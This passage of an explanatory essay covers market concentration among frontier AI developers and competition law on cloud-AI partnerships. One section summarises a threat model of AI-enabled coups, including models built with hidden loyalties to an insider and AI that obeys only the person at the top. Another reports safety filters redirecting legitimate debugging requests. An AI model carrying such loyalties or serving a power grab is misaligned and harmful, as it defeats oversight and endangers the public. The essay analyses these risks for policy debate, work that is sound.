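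Grogan thinks these costs are unnecessary, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. That figure leaves out what DeepSeek spent on earlier experiments, staff and chips. It shows that a follower can train a good model cheaply once it knows how, but not that anyone could have developed the first such model for $6 million.

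### Why large developers have an advantage

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), explain how this cost structure favours large developers. A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. If F is that fixed cost, c is the cost of serving one user and q is the number of users, then

average cost per user = F/q + c.

If the fixed cost F is $25 billion a year, a developer with a billion users has to recover $25 a year from each of them, on top of the cost of serving them. A rival with the same fixed cost and 100 million users has to recover $250 from each. One model can also write code, translate and answer legal questions, so a developer can spread the cost over many products. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip towards very few firms, although they describe the competition they observed as fierce.

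The advantage is smaller than in ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing. Half of OpenAI's compute goes to serving users, and the amount needed for this grows as more people use its models.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) adds that the advantage can build on itself, because compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. The record of who has led suggests that this feedback is fairly weak so far. Google has more chips than anyone else and a very profitable advertising business, yet it led for only 39 days.

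### How followers keep up

A follower doesn't have to pay the leader's whole fixed cost. If it could reach the leader's previous level for a tenth of that cost, a follower with 100 million users would have the same fixed cost per user as a leader with a billion. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how cheaply others can copy its work.

Copying a leading model's performance can take far less computation than training the original. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 reached nearly the same score six months later. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained its model with about one eighty-sixth of the computation. This is an extreme case. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI probably used its compute inefficiently.

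Some of the saving comes from ideas that spread between companies. When OpenAI released the first model that reasons step by step, several other laboratories had their own versions within months. Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google complained someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers.

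Epoch AI concludes that these methods narrow the gap without closing it. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation might cut the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not by ten. It also works less well for small models. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. Leading laboratories can also copy new ideas from open models as easily as followers can copy them from closed ones.

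Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. If the leaders stopped selling their best models to the public, followers would lose one of their most effective methods.

### Would AI that does AI research widen the lead?

Faster progress would widen the capability gap even if followers stayed the same number of months behind. At 14 points a year, a four-month delay is a gap of about 5 points. If AI tripled the rate of progress, the same delay would be a gap of 14 points. The delay could also grow, because a developer can use its newest model for research before anyone outside has access to it.

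Progress shows some signs of speeding up. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. As Anthropic's chief executive, he sees models that outsiders don't, but he also has a company to promote. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on a recalculated scale, five points more than GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend.

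Other evidence suggests that AI is still far from replacing researchers. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. In April, Epoch AI described the help that laboratories get from their own models as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Experiments also take compute, so a laboratory that gained a thousand AI researchers overnight couldn't run a thousand times as many experiments.

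Even if AI is speeding up research, it hasn't let one developer get far ahead of the others. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in the month Fable 5.2 was released. The developers just behind the leaders are more likely to fall further behind, since they have less compute to run AI researchers and no access to the leaders' unreleased models. That gap had not widened steadily up to August 2026, but that was before the latest jump in the record.

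### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The most serious danger people have raised is that a small group could use AI to take over a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse to help. If AI could do their work, their refusal would no longer stop it.

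Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that the army and government later rely on. Or a group could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

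Concentration matters most when it gives one developer exclusive access to the strongest models. At present that access would not last long, because three developers are close in capability and open-weight models are four to seven months behind. A lead of a few months would probably not be enough to take over a country with today's models, but it might be if AI research sped up so much that four months brought several years of progress.

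A hidden loyalty requires that many institutions use the same developer's models and that nobody outside the company can inspect them properly, but the developer doesn't need a lead over its competitors. Several suppliers would help, since a government could use one company's model to check the work of another's.

This argument is about AI systems that don't exist yet, which would have to be both much more capable than today's and trusted with weapons or administration. The probability of a coup is therefore very hard to estimate. But a successful one could be difficult to reverse, and inspecting models for hidden loyalties is a small burden by comparison, so precautions are reasonable even if the probability is low.

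### Influence over the rules

A more ordinary danger is that developers shape the laws that apply to them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer published a full plan for federal rules in June 2026, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. The plan would copy state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and bar the states from making their own. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also accepts that federal law should override state law, but only on the safety matters the federal law covers.

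Legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, but few people outside the companies that build frontier models have worked on them. The fewer of these companies there are, the harder it is for legislators to find an expert with no stake in the outcome.

Developers also set rules through their terms of service, which determine what customers may ask a model to do and what research outsiders may do on it. Marciniak calls this "private governance" and thinks the risk is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no way to appeal. Most business customers can currently switch between three leading developers and many cheaper open models.

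### Shared failures and hidden models

When many people depend on one model, a single decision about it affects all of them at once. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. When Fable 5 came back, new filters redirected risky-looking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the filters also redirected legitimate debugging requests, and that Fable 5's score on one test fell by about 10 points. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had to accept the change or move to another model. Switching doesn't always help, because rival models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, as Marciniak notes.

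The public may also never see the strongest models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff or a few chosen customers gains an advantage that no public ranking records. The index would then show developers close together even if one were well ahead.

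### Would more developers be safer?

Spreading the ability to build such models has dangers too. Suppose each of n developers has an independent probability p of releasing something catastrophic in a given year. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. A regulator with fifty inspectors can also examine three laboratories more thoroughly than it can examine thirty.

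However, p depends on how developers behave, and having fewer of them doesn't necessarily make them careful. Two companies with almost equally capable models may rush more than ten whose models differ widely. OpenAI and Anthropic released new leading models in the same month of 2026 while cutting prices, so three leaders are evidently enough for a race. A single developer would have nobody to race, but it would also have the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

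Open-weight models raise the risk of misuse directly, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

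In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting powerful models to a few developers. They say the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread, so a restriction would require intrusive enforcement. The permitted companies would gain power, and everyone who relied on their models would share the same weaknesses. The policy would also fail abruptly if one model leaked. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences at the points where attackers have to act, such as software and email systems.

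The Firefox result supports both sides. An open model made the attacks cheap, but delivering Firefox fixes to users sooner could prevent many of them without restricting any model. Defences against a new disease take much longer to build, so the case for restricting access is stronger for models that would help someone make a biological weapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a more capable model quickly gives its owner power over the world, because people and institutions take years to adopt new technology. This is probably their deepest disagreement with Davidson and his colleagues. If adoption is slow, a lead of a few months is worth little, and there is little reason to accept the concentration that comes with restrictions. But a short lead could matter a lot if AI can act without waiting for others to adopt it, for example by attacking computer networks.

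The delay of a few months between closed and open models is a partial compromise. Defenders get time to use the stronger model first, and everyone else can eventually inspect and modify one that is nearly as good. Nobody planned this delay, and it could shrink or grow with the next technical advance.

### When the US government overrode a developer

A government can still override frontier developers, however powerful they are. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers got the models back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

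An executive order of the same month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had proposed only a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Lawfare analysis argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice. The administration needed no new law to withdraw the models, so developers can't count on staying out of its reach until Congress acts.

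Two days before the withdrawal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The government then removed Anthropic's models, though it used export controls rather than the testing system he had in mind.

The action affected only a company under American jurisdiction, and it could do so only because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. The Commerce Department could not have withdrawn an open-weight model from everyone who had already downloaded it.

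Government control also moves the danger of concentrated power to the state. Officials who can withdraw a model on short notice may also be able to demand special access to it, and one of the cases that worries Davidson and his colleagues is a head of state with exclusive access. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, courts, legislators and the public can't easily check how officials use their power.

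### What outside testing costs

Developers and critics have proposed ways to let outsiders check a model without giving everyone a copy. Under Anthropic's June framework, as The Decoder describes it, large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

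Evaluators need proper access for this to work. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, examined Fable 5 before its launch, the model's safeguards redirected about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the results reflected a mixture of the two models. Safeguards that make misuse harder therefore also make it harder to find out what the model can do.

Testing adds to the fixed cost F, so a large developer can afford it more easily than a small one. Some proposals exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the burden. Open-weight developers couldn't comply with an order to reverse a release, so a law that required every frontier release to be reversible would in effect ban open weights at the frontier.

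Evaluators who work inside a company can examine models that it hasn't released. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and has promised them access similar to an employee's. This is one of the few measures that could detect a secret lead or a hidden loyalty, and it doesn't require the company to publish anything. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, so a law that guarantees access would be better than a promise the company can withdraw.

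### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and slower progress at the frontier. He opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

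The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, or about one every 11 weeks. If each counted as a frontier advance, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for less than a fifth of the time until the next release. A 90-day wait would last longer than the interval between releases. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might take six more generations to reach a dangerous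 level, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often by making it harder for competitors to enter. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

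Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to the September essay. He agrees that commercial pressure pushes developers towards recklessness and that regulation can change this. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think its chief executive should decide how fast all developers proceed.

Some of the proposals are more open to the charge of regulatory capture than others. Audits and risk reports cost a large developer about as much as a small one, so they favour large companies like Anthropic unless the law exempts small developers or pays for the testing. A general limit on pace could also protect the current leaders if it stopped a challenger from overtaking them.

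The waiting period, by contrast, slows whoever is ahead and gives followers time to catch up, because Anthropic applies it only to models that advance the frontier. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unwise to support a law with that condition. The rule would disadvantage Anthropic less if its competitors had to follow it too, but antitrust law might not allow developers to agree to that among themselves. This may be why Amodei wants a law instead.

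Congress may soon consider such a law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans have done little to regulate AI, and that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have called for a bill. The White House could still resist it. Any waiting period would need evaluators inside the companies to enforce it, because nobody outside can see which model a company's researchers are using.

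## What can competition policy do about hubs and partnerships?

Competition law already covers AI companies and their investors, whereas a compulsory waiting period for frontier models would need a new act of Congress. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have examined the largest partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and left all of them in place, partly because these partnerships don't fit neatly into competition law's categories.

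### One partnership, four legal categories

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI could fall into four categories of competition law at once. Microsoft bought a stake in OpenAI, which may amount to a merger. Both companies sell AI models and chatbots, so a promise by either to stay out of part of that business would be an agreement between rivals. For years OpenAI had to get its cloud computing from Microsoft under an exclusive supply contract. The two also designed supercomputers together, which is ordinary cooperation and usually lawful.

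What an authority has to prove depends on the category.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merger or investment | Clayton Act: buying shares or assets is illegal if it may substantially lessen competition | Merger Regulation: the buyer must gain lasting control, and the deal must significantly impede competition | Enterprise Act: the buyer must gain at least "material influence", and the deal must substantially lessen competition |
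| Agreement | Sherman Act, section 1: no unreasonable restraint of trade | Article 101: no restriction of competition, unless consumers share in benefits that outweigh it | Competition Act, Chapter I: much like Article 101 |
| Conduct of one powerful company | Sherman Act, section 2: no gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals | Article 102: no abuse of a dominant position | Competition Act, Chapter II: much like Article 102 |

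The merger rules differ most in how much influence the buyer must have for them to apply. American law covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares, except by a purely passive investor, so an agency can challenge a minority stake without proving control. But American agencies must persuade a court to block a deal (Willkie, *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime*, 2026), while Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can prohibit a merger itself.

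Exclusive contracts are usually legal in all three places. An authority has to show that the contract shuts competitors out of a substantial part of the market, and the companies can argue that nobody would have invested without it.

### Why 200 points doesn't mean low concentration

In the network of business deals that Cen and colleagues built, the HHI was 0.020, or 200 points on the regulators' scale. The American merger guidelines of 2023 presume that a merger is harmful if it raises a market's HHI by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Comparing the two figures is meaningless because the guidelines calculate the HHI from firms' market shares, not from a network of deals, so the network's low figure doesn't show that AI is below the threshold.

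When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

A merger between two organisations with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab. This increase can't exceed a² + b², which is itself no more than the whole index, so a merger can at most double the HHI. If Google and Nvidia merged, the network's HHI would therefore rise to at most 400 points, leaving aside the ties between them, but few competition economists would conclude that the merger was harmless.

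The index is so low because it counts ties of every kind and includes the customers. Suppose one company sells all the world's AI chips to 1,000 customers, and each customer also has ties to nine other customers. In the market for chips, the HHI is 10,000, the highest possible. In the network, the monopolist has 1,000 of the 11,000 tie-ends and each customer has 10, so

HHI = (1,000/11,000)² + 1,000 × (10/11,000)² = 0.0091,

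or 91 points. A complete monopoly would look less concentrated than the real network does.

To decide which products compete with each other, regulators usually imagine one company controlling a group of products and work out whether it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If the price rise is t and the profit margin is m, both as shares of the original price, the rise is profitable only if the company loses less than t/(t + m) of its sales. With a 5% rise and a 45% margin, the limit is 10%. If more than 10% of the demand for rented AI chips would move to ordinary processors, the market has to include both. That is unlikely, because training a large model on ordinary processors is not feasible. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) cites the authority's provisional finding that renting AI chips is a separate market from renting ordinary processors.

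Concentration looks very different when measured by shares of sales instead of shares of ties. According to Rikap's report for Common Wealth, Amazon had about 33% of the world cloud market in 2023, Microsoft 22% and Google 11%. Together they contribute 33² + 22² + 11² = 1,694 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and smaller providers would bring the total close to 1,800. A merger of Microsoft's and Google's clouds would add 2 × 22 × 11 = 484 points. These shares cover all cloud services, not only AI computing, but they do measure something a merger regulator could use.

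### The American study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition agencies, ordered five companies to hand over information about the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had reportedly invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

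The staff found that the cloud companies received equity or rights to profit, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud. Anthropic, for example, reportedly committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon had then agreed to invest. The investors also got information about the developers' models, finances and customers that other companies couldn't get, and could use it to develop competing products.

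The FTC staff worried that a cloud company might withhold computing from its partner's competitors. Whether that would pay depends on the size of its stake. If it receives a share α of the partner's profit, the partner gains G when a competitor can't get computing, and the cloud company loses a margin M by turning that competitor away, then withholding pays when

αG > M.

Suppose that G is $400 million and M is $150 million. A full owner would withhold computing, because it would gain $400 million and lose $150 million. An investor with a quarter of the profit would not, because it would gain only $100 million. But if other customers are waiting for the same chips, the cloud company can sell to them instead, and M might fall to $20 million. Then even the minority investor would profit from refusing.

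A shortage therefore makes minority stakes more dangerous, and the FTC's documents describe a shortage in 2023. A cloud company wrote internally that year that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed AI chips for short periods. This shows scarcity but does not prove favouritism, because the company may have preferred customers who signed long contracts.

The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They had evidence from only the five companies, and wrote that analysing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson (2025) supported publication in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, three days before he became the FTC's chairman. Because of the report's limits, he told readers to skip the section on possible harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

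Ferguson was right that the study doesn't show harm, but the staff's concerns are specific enough to test. For instance, an agency could ask start-ups how long they wait for chips, and compare waiting times for those with and without a cloud company as an investor.

Some of the FTC's study is out of date because OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud, which makes exclusivity a smaller problem than it was. Shared investors may now be a bigger problem. Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI and Microsoft owns part of Anthropic, so the two largest cloud companies each have financial ties to both developers. An investor in both gains less when one takes customers from the other, and may learn both developers' plans. No public evidence shows that Amazon or Microsoft has misused this position, but the study ended too early to look for any.

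### Britain's five decisions

In April 2024, the CMA identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Because the CMA started with those six companies, its findings don't show how much of the industry they account for. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*, the CMA planned to monitor the partnerships closely in case they extended the six companies' existing power.

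British law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to decide that policy, and a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that takes the buyer up a level. In AI cases it considers whether contracts for computing or distribution create a dependency that lets one partner influence the other's commercial policy. This test is close to Emerson's idea of power as dependence, much closer than any count of ties. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA's earlier cases had mostly concerned minority shareholdings, and that the AI cases gave it an opportunity to consider contracts.

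The target must also have turnover of more than £100 million in Britain, or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service there. The turnover threshold was £70 million until the end of 2024.

| Partnership | Decision | Could the CMA review it as a merger? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft-Mistral | May 2024 | No, the contracts were too small to make Mistral dependent |
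| Microsoft-Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, but it found no harm |
| Amazon-Anthropic | September 2024 | No, Anthropic's British sales and the joint share of supply were too low |
| Google-Anthropic | November 2024 | No, Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft-OpenAI | March 2025 | No, Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control |

The reason for the Mistral decision comes from Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024).

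When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft told the CMA about its new $10 billion investment. The CMA again did not investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that this hadn't changed. It opened an investigation only in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped to bring back Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and the case took fifteen months.

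By then the four-month deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed. The authority could act only if Microsoft had since gained the ability to decide OpenAI's policy. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but later told the authority that Microsoft had potential levers over five critical inputs. It gave examples of their use, but the details are blacked out in the published decision. The authority concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but could not decide OpenAI's policy, particularly because a new agreement in January 2025 had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computing.

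This is a serious gap in the law. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to over $13 billion, and OpenAI went from a research company to the maker of ChatGPT, without Microsoft crossing the legal threshold for a merger review. An authority that waits until a partnership becomes important may no longer be able to review it. The CMA stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

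The Anthropic decisions were more straightforward. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA didn't need to decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The deal had some features of control, including Amazon's right to be told about a possible takeover in time to make a counteroffer, but Anthropic could use other cloud providers and sell its models elsewhere. Anthropic has grown since then and its UK turnover has very probably passed the threshold, so a similar investment today could get a full review if it gave the investor new influence.

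The Google case depended on whether Google could influence Anthropic's policy. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Google had non-voting shares, a right to be consulted and non-exclusive contracts. The CMA examined many internal documents and found no sign that it could. That seems reasonable, since Amazon was offering the same things as Google. But some of Google's rights were in a private letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

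Ministers have since proposed to narrow the authority's powers. In January 2026 they published a list of factors that could show material influence, including a shareholding of at least 15%, board seats and commercial contracts (Chambers, *Merger Control 2026*). The law firm Macfarlanes thinks the list is so broad that little would change, and says the authority would still have had grounds for its AI inquiries (*Refining the UK competition regime*, reprinted by Mondaq). The King's Speech in May confirmed that a Competition Reform Bill would follow (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Pushing ahead*).

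### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but didn't buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* still treats the deal as a merger, because the team could carry on its previous work inside Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team with the right know-how may count as a merger even if the buyer gets nothing else.

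The CMA used visits to chatbot websites to show that it could review the deal. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of these visits in Britain, of which Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot, so it almost certainly supplied most of that share. Microsoft's tie to OpenAI therefore allowed the CMA to review its deal with Inflection.

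The authority then cleared the deal. Pi had few users and hadn't been able to keep its numbers up. Competitors weren't worried by its main selling point, a focus on emotional intelligence, and could easily have copied its features.

This method may not survive the reforms. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* explains that the authority can currently measure shares of supply however it sees fit. The proposed law would limit it to six criteria, including value, quantity and capacity, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. Visits to a free website might count as a quantity, but a company's lawyers would surely dispute that. The change could affect many cases, because more than three quarters of recent first-stage merger reviews relied on the share-of-supply test.

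In Steptoe's *Global Competition Review quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's decision* (2024), the lawyer Ronan Scanlan warned that a vast number of companies might now have to check whether their hiring counts as a merger. That looks exaggerated for ordinary recruitment, because the CMA counts hiring as a merger only if a business activity moves with the staff. The concern is fair for a company that hires, say, eight of a start-up's twelve researchers.

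Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August. The FTC staff mention both deals and the senior jobs the founders received. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive of the coding start-up Windsurf and licensed the start-up's technology, reportedly for $2.4 billion. In December 2025 Groq announced that it would license its chip technology to Nvidia and that Nvidia would hire its founder, Jonathan Ross.

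Groq would be a much harder case than Inflection. It designs chips for running models, where Nvidia probably faces the most competition. The licence is non-exclusive, so in principle Groq can offer the same technology to others, but its customers may doubt that it can design new chips without the people who designed the last generation. An authority would need to find out whether Groq could still win customers from Nvidia.

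### The European Commission, South Korea and Japan

The European Commission also looked at Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so the Merger Regulation didn't apply. Instead, it sent Microsoft questions about exclusivity under the rules on agreements between companies. The Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger, but Inflection's European sales were too small for an automatic review. Seven EU countries had asked it to take the case anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves.

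In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms. It said it aimed to finish within about a year. It has also drafted new merger guidelines that give more weight to innovation and investment, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. The guidelines could make it easier for a cloud company to defend a partnership by pointing to the data centres it paid for.

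South Korea's and Japan's competition authorities have mostly published studies. South Korea's December 2024 report covers access to chips, data and staff, and discusses whether merger rules should cover deals like Inflection's. Japan's authority published a discussion paper in October 2024 and a fuller report in June 2025. Its concerns include companies that favour their own AI products or use partnerships to secure scarce experts. Developers in both countries buy chips and cloud services from American hubs, so their authorities may care more about access than about who owns OpenAI.

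### Which remedies would reduce dependence?

**Notification of minority stakes** lets an authority act before a deadline passes, though it doesn't remove any dependence by itself. American companies have to report large purchases of voting shares in advance, but generally not purchases of non-voting shares, which are what Amazon and Google had in Anthropic. A new rule could cover only investors that also supply the company or buy from it. This would leave most deals alone, because the Bank for International Settlements found that such deals are a small minority of those between AI firms, though they account for nearly half of the value. The rule would cause some delay, which matters more to a start-up about to run out of cash than to Anthropic.

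**Limits on exclusivity** let a developer buy computing from other suppliers or sell its models elsewhere, but they can also discourage suppliers from investing. Microsoft built a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models, which would have been reckless without some assurance that OpenAI would use it. A minimum spending commitment can provide that assurance without banning the developer from using other suppliers. But if the minimum covers nearly everything the developer needs, it works like an exclusive contract. A sensible limit would therefore depend on what share of the developer's needs the contract covers, and would let the commitment last only until the supplier has had time to recover its investment.

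Competition policy can **make it easier to switch between clouds**. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose rules on them. In March 2026 the authority's board chose not to prioritise this. It accepted steps by both companies on "egress fees", the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and on making clouds work together. The CMA opened a strategic market status investigation only into Microsoft's business software.

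Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* (2026) points out that the cloud commitments are not binding. The CMA's board also departed from the advice of its independent inquiry group, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* notes. Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* attributes the decision partly to the government's emphasis on growth and partly to how fast the technology is changing. Voluntary steps help customers sooner than a long investigation would, but the companies could reverse them once the authority loses interest. The EU has gone further with its Data Act, which bans switching charges from January 2027.

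Lower egress fees would help a hospital or a small software company more than a frontier developer. At an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte, moving ten million gigabytes costs $500,000, which is little compared with a $4 billion contract. A large developer stays with its cloud provider because of the contract and because its software is written for one company's chips. Lowering the fees would therefore cost little and is unlikely to discourage investment, but it wouldn't loosen the most important partnerships.

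**Access duties** would require a hub to supply others on fair terms. For models, this would address the CMA's concern that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's technology from competing clouds, though the contract changes of April 2026 have mostly done that already. For computing, a duty wouldn't add capacity. If a cloud company has room for one developer and three apply, a regulator can change which one gets the place, but two will still be left out. A company that has to share new data centres at a regulated price also has less reason to build them, which could prolong the shortage. Banning a company from favouring its own partner would be less risky, because the company could still charge whatever other customers would pay.

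**Separation** would stop cloud companies from owning AI developers or developing their own models. In the formula above, it sets α to zero, so an investor no longer profits from harming its partner's competitors. Developers would still need as much computing but would lose some of their richest investors. Separation would also split up Google, whose chips are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's. A milder version would keep staff who see a developer's confidential plans apart from those who build competing models. This would address the information problem in the FTC's study without reducing investment much, though outsiders would find it hard to check that the staff were kept apart.

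Marciniak argues that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient. None of these remedies would create a second TSMC, for example. They work best where an alternative already exists and a contract or a switching cost prevents a customer from using it.

### The value of large companies' research

The strongest objection to separation comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that receives funding from technology companies. In *Tip of the Iceberg*, ITIF calculates that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, compared with a federal research budget of $172 billion. The companies also made over $250 billion in capital investments.

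ITIF argues that much of the benefit large companies create goes to others. Google DeepMind released its predictions of 200 million protein structures for free, and former employees of the large companies have founded thousands of start-ups. Profits from an established business can also pay for research that ordinary investors would abandon. Amazon's devices division lost over $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, partly on voice recognition. ITIF adds that the prospect of an acquisition attracts money to start-ups, and that blocking acquisitions has sometimes led start-ups to fail.

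The Transformer supports ITIF's argument, since Google paid for the research and OpenAI built its business on it. But the $227 billion total includes a lot of ordinary product development, and it doesn't show how much less the companies would spend under stricter rules. Companies also do research because they fear competitors. OpenAI's success seems to have pushed Google and Microsoft to invest far more in AI, which wouldn't have happened if either had bought OpenAI early and kept its models in-house.

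ITIF's argument is strongest against separation and broad access duties, which could reduce the profits that fund research or the reward for building data centres. It is weak against notification or cheaper switching. Letting customers move their data for less, for example, is very unlikely to make Amazon cancel a chip programme.

### Can competitors cooperate on safety?

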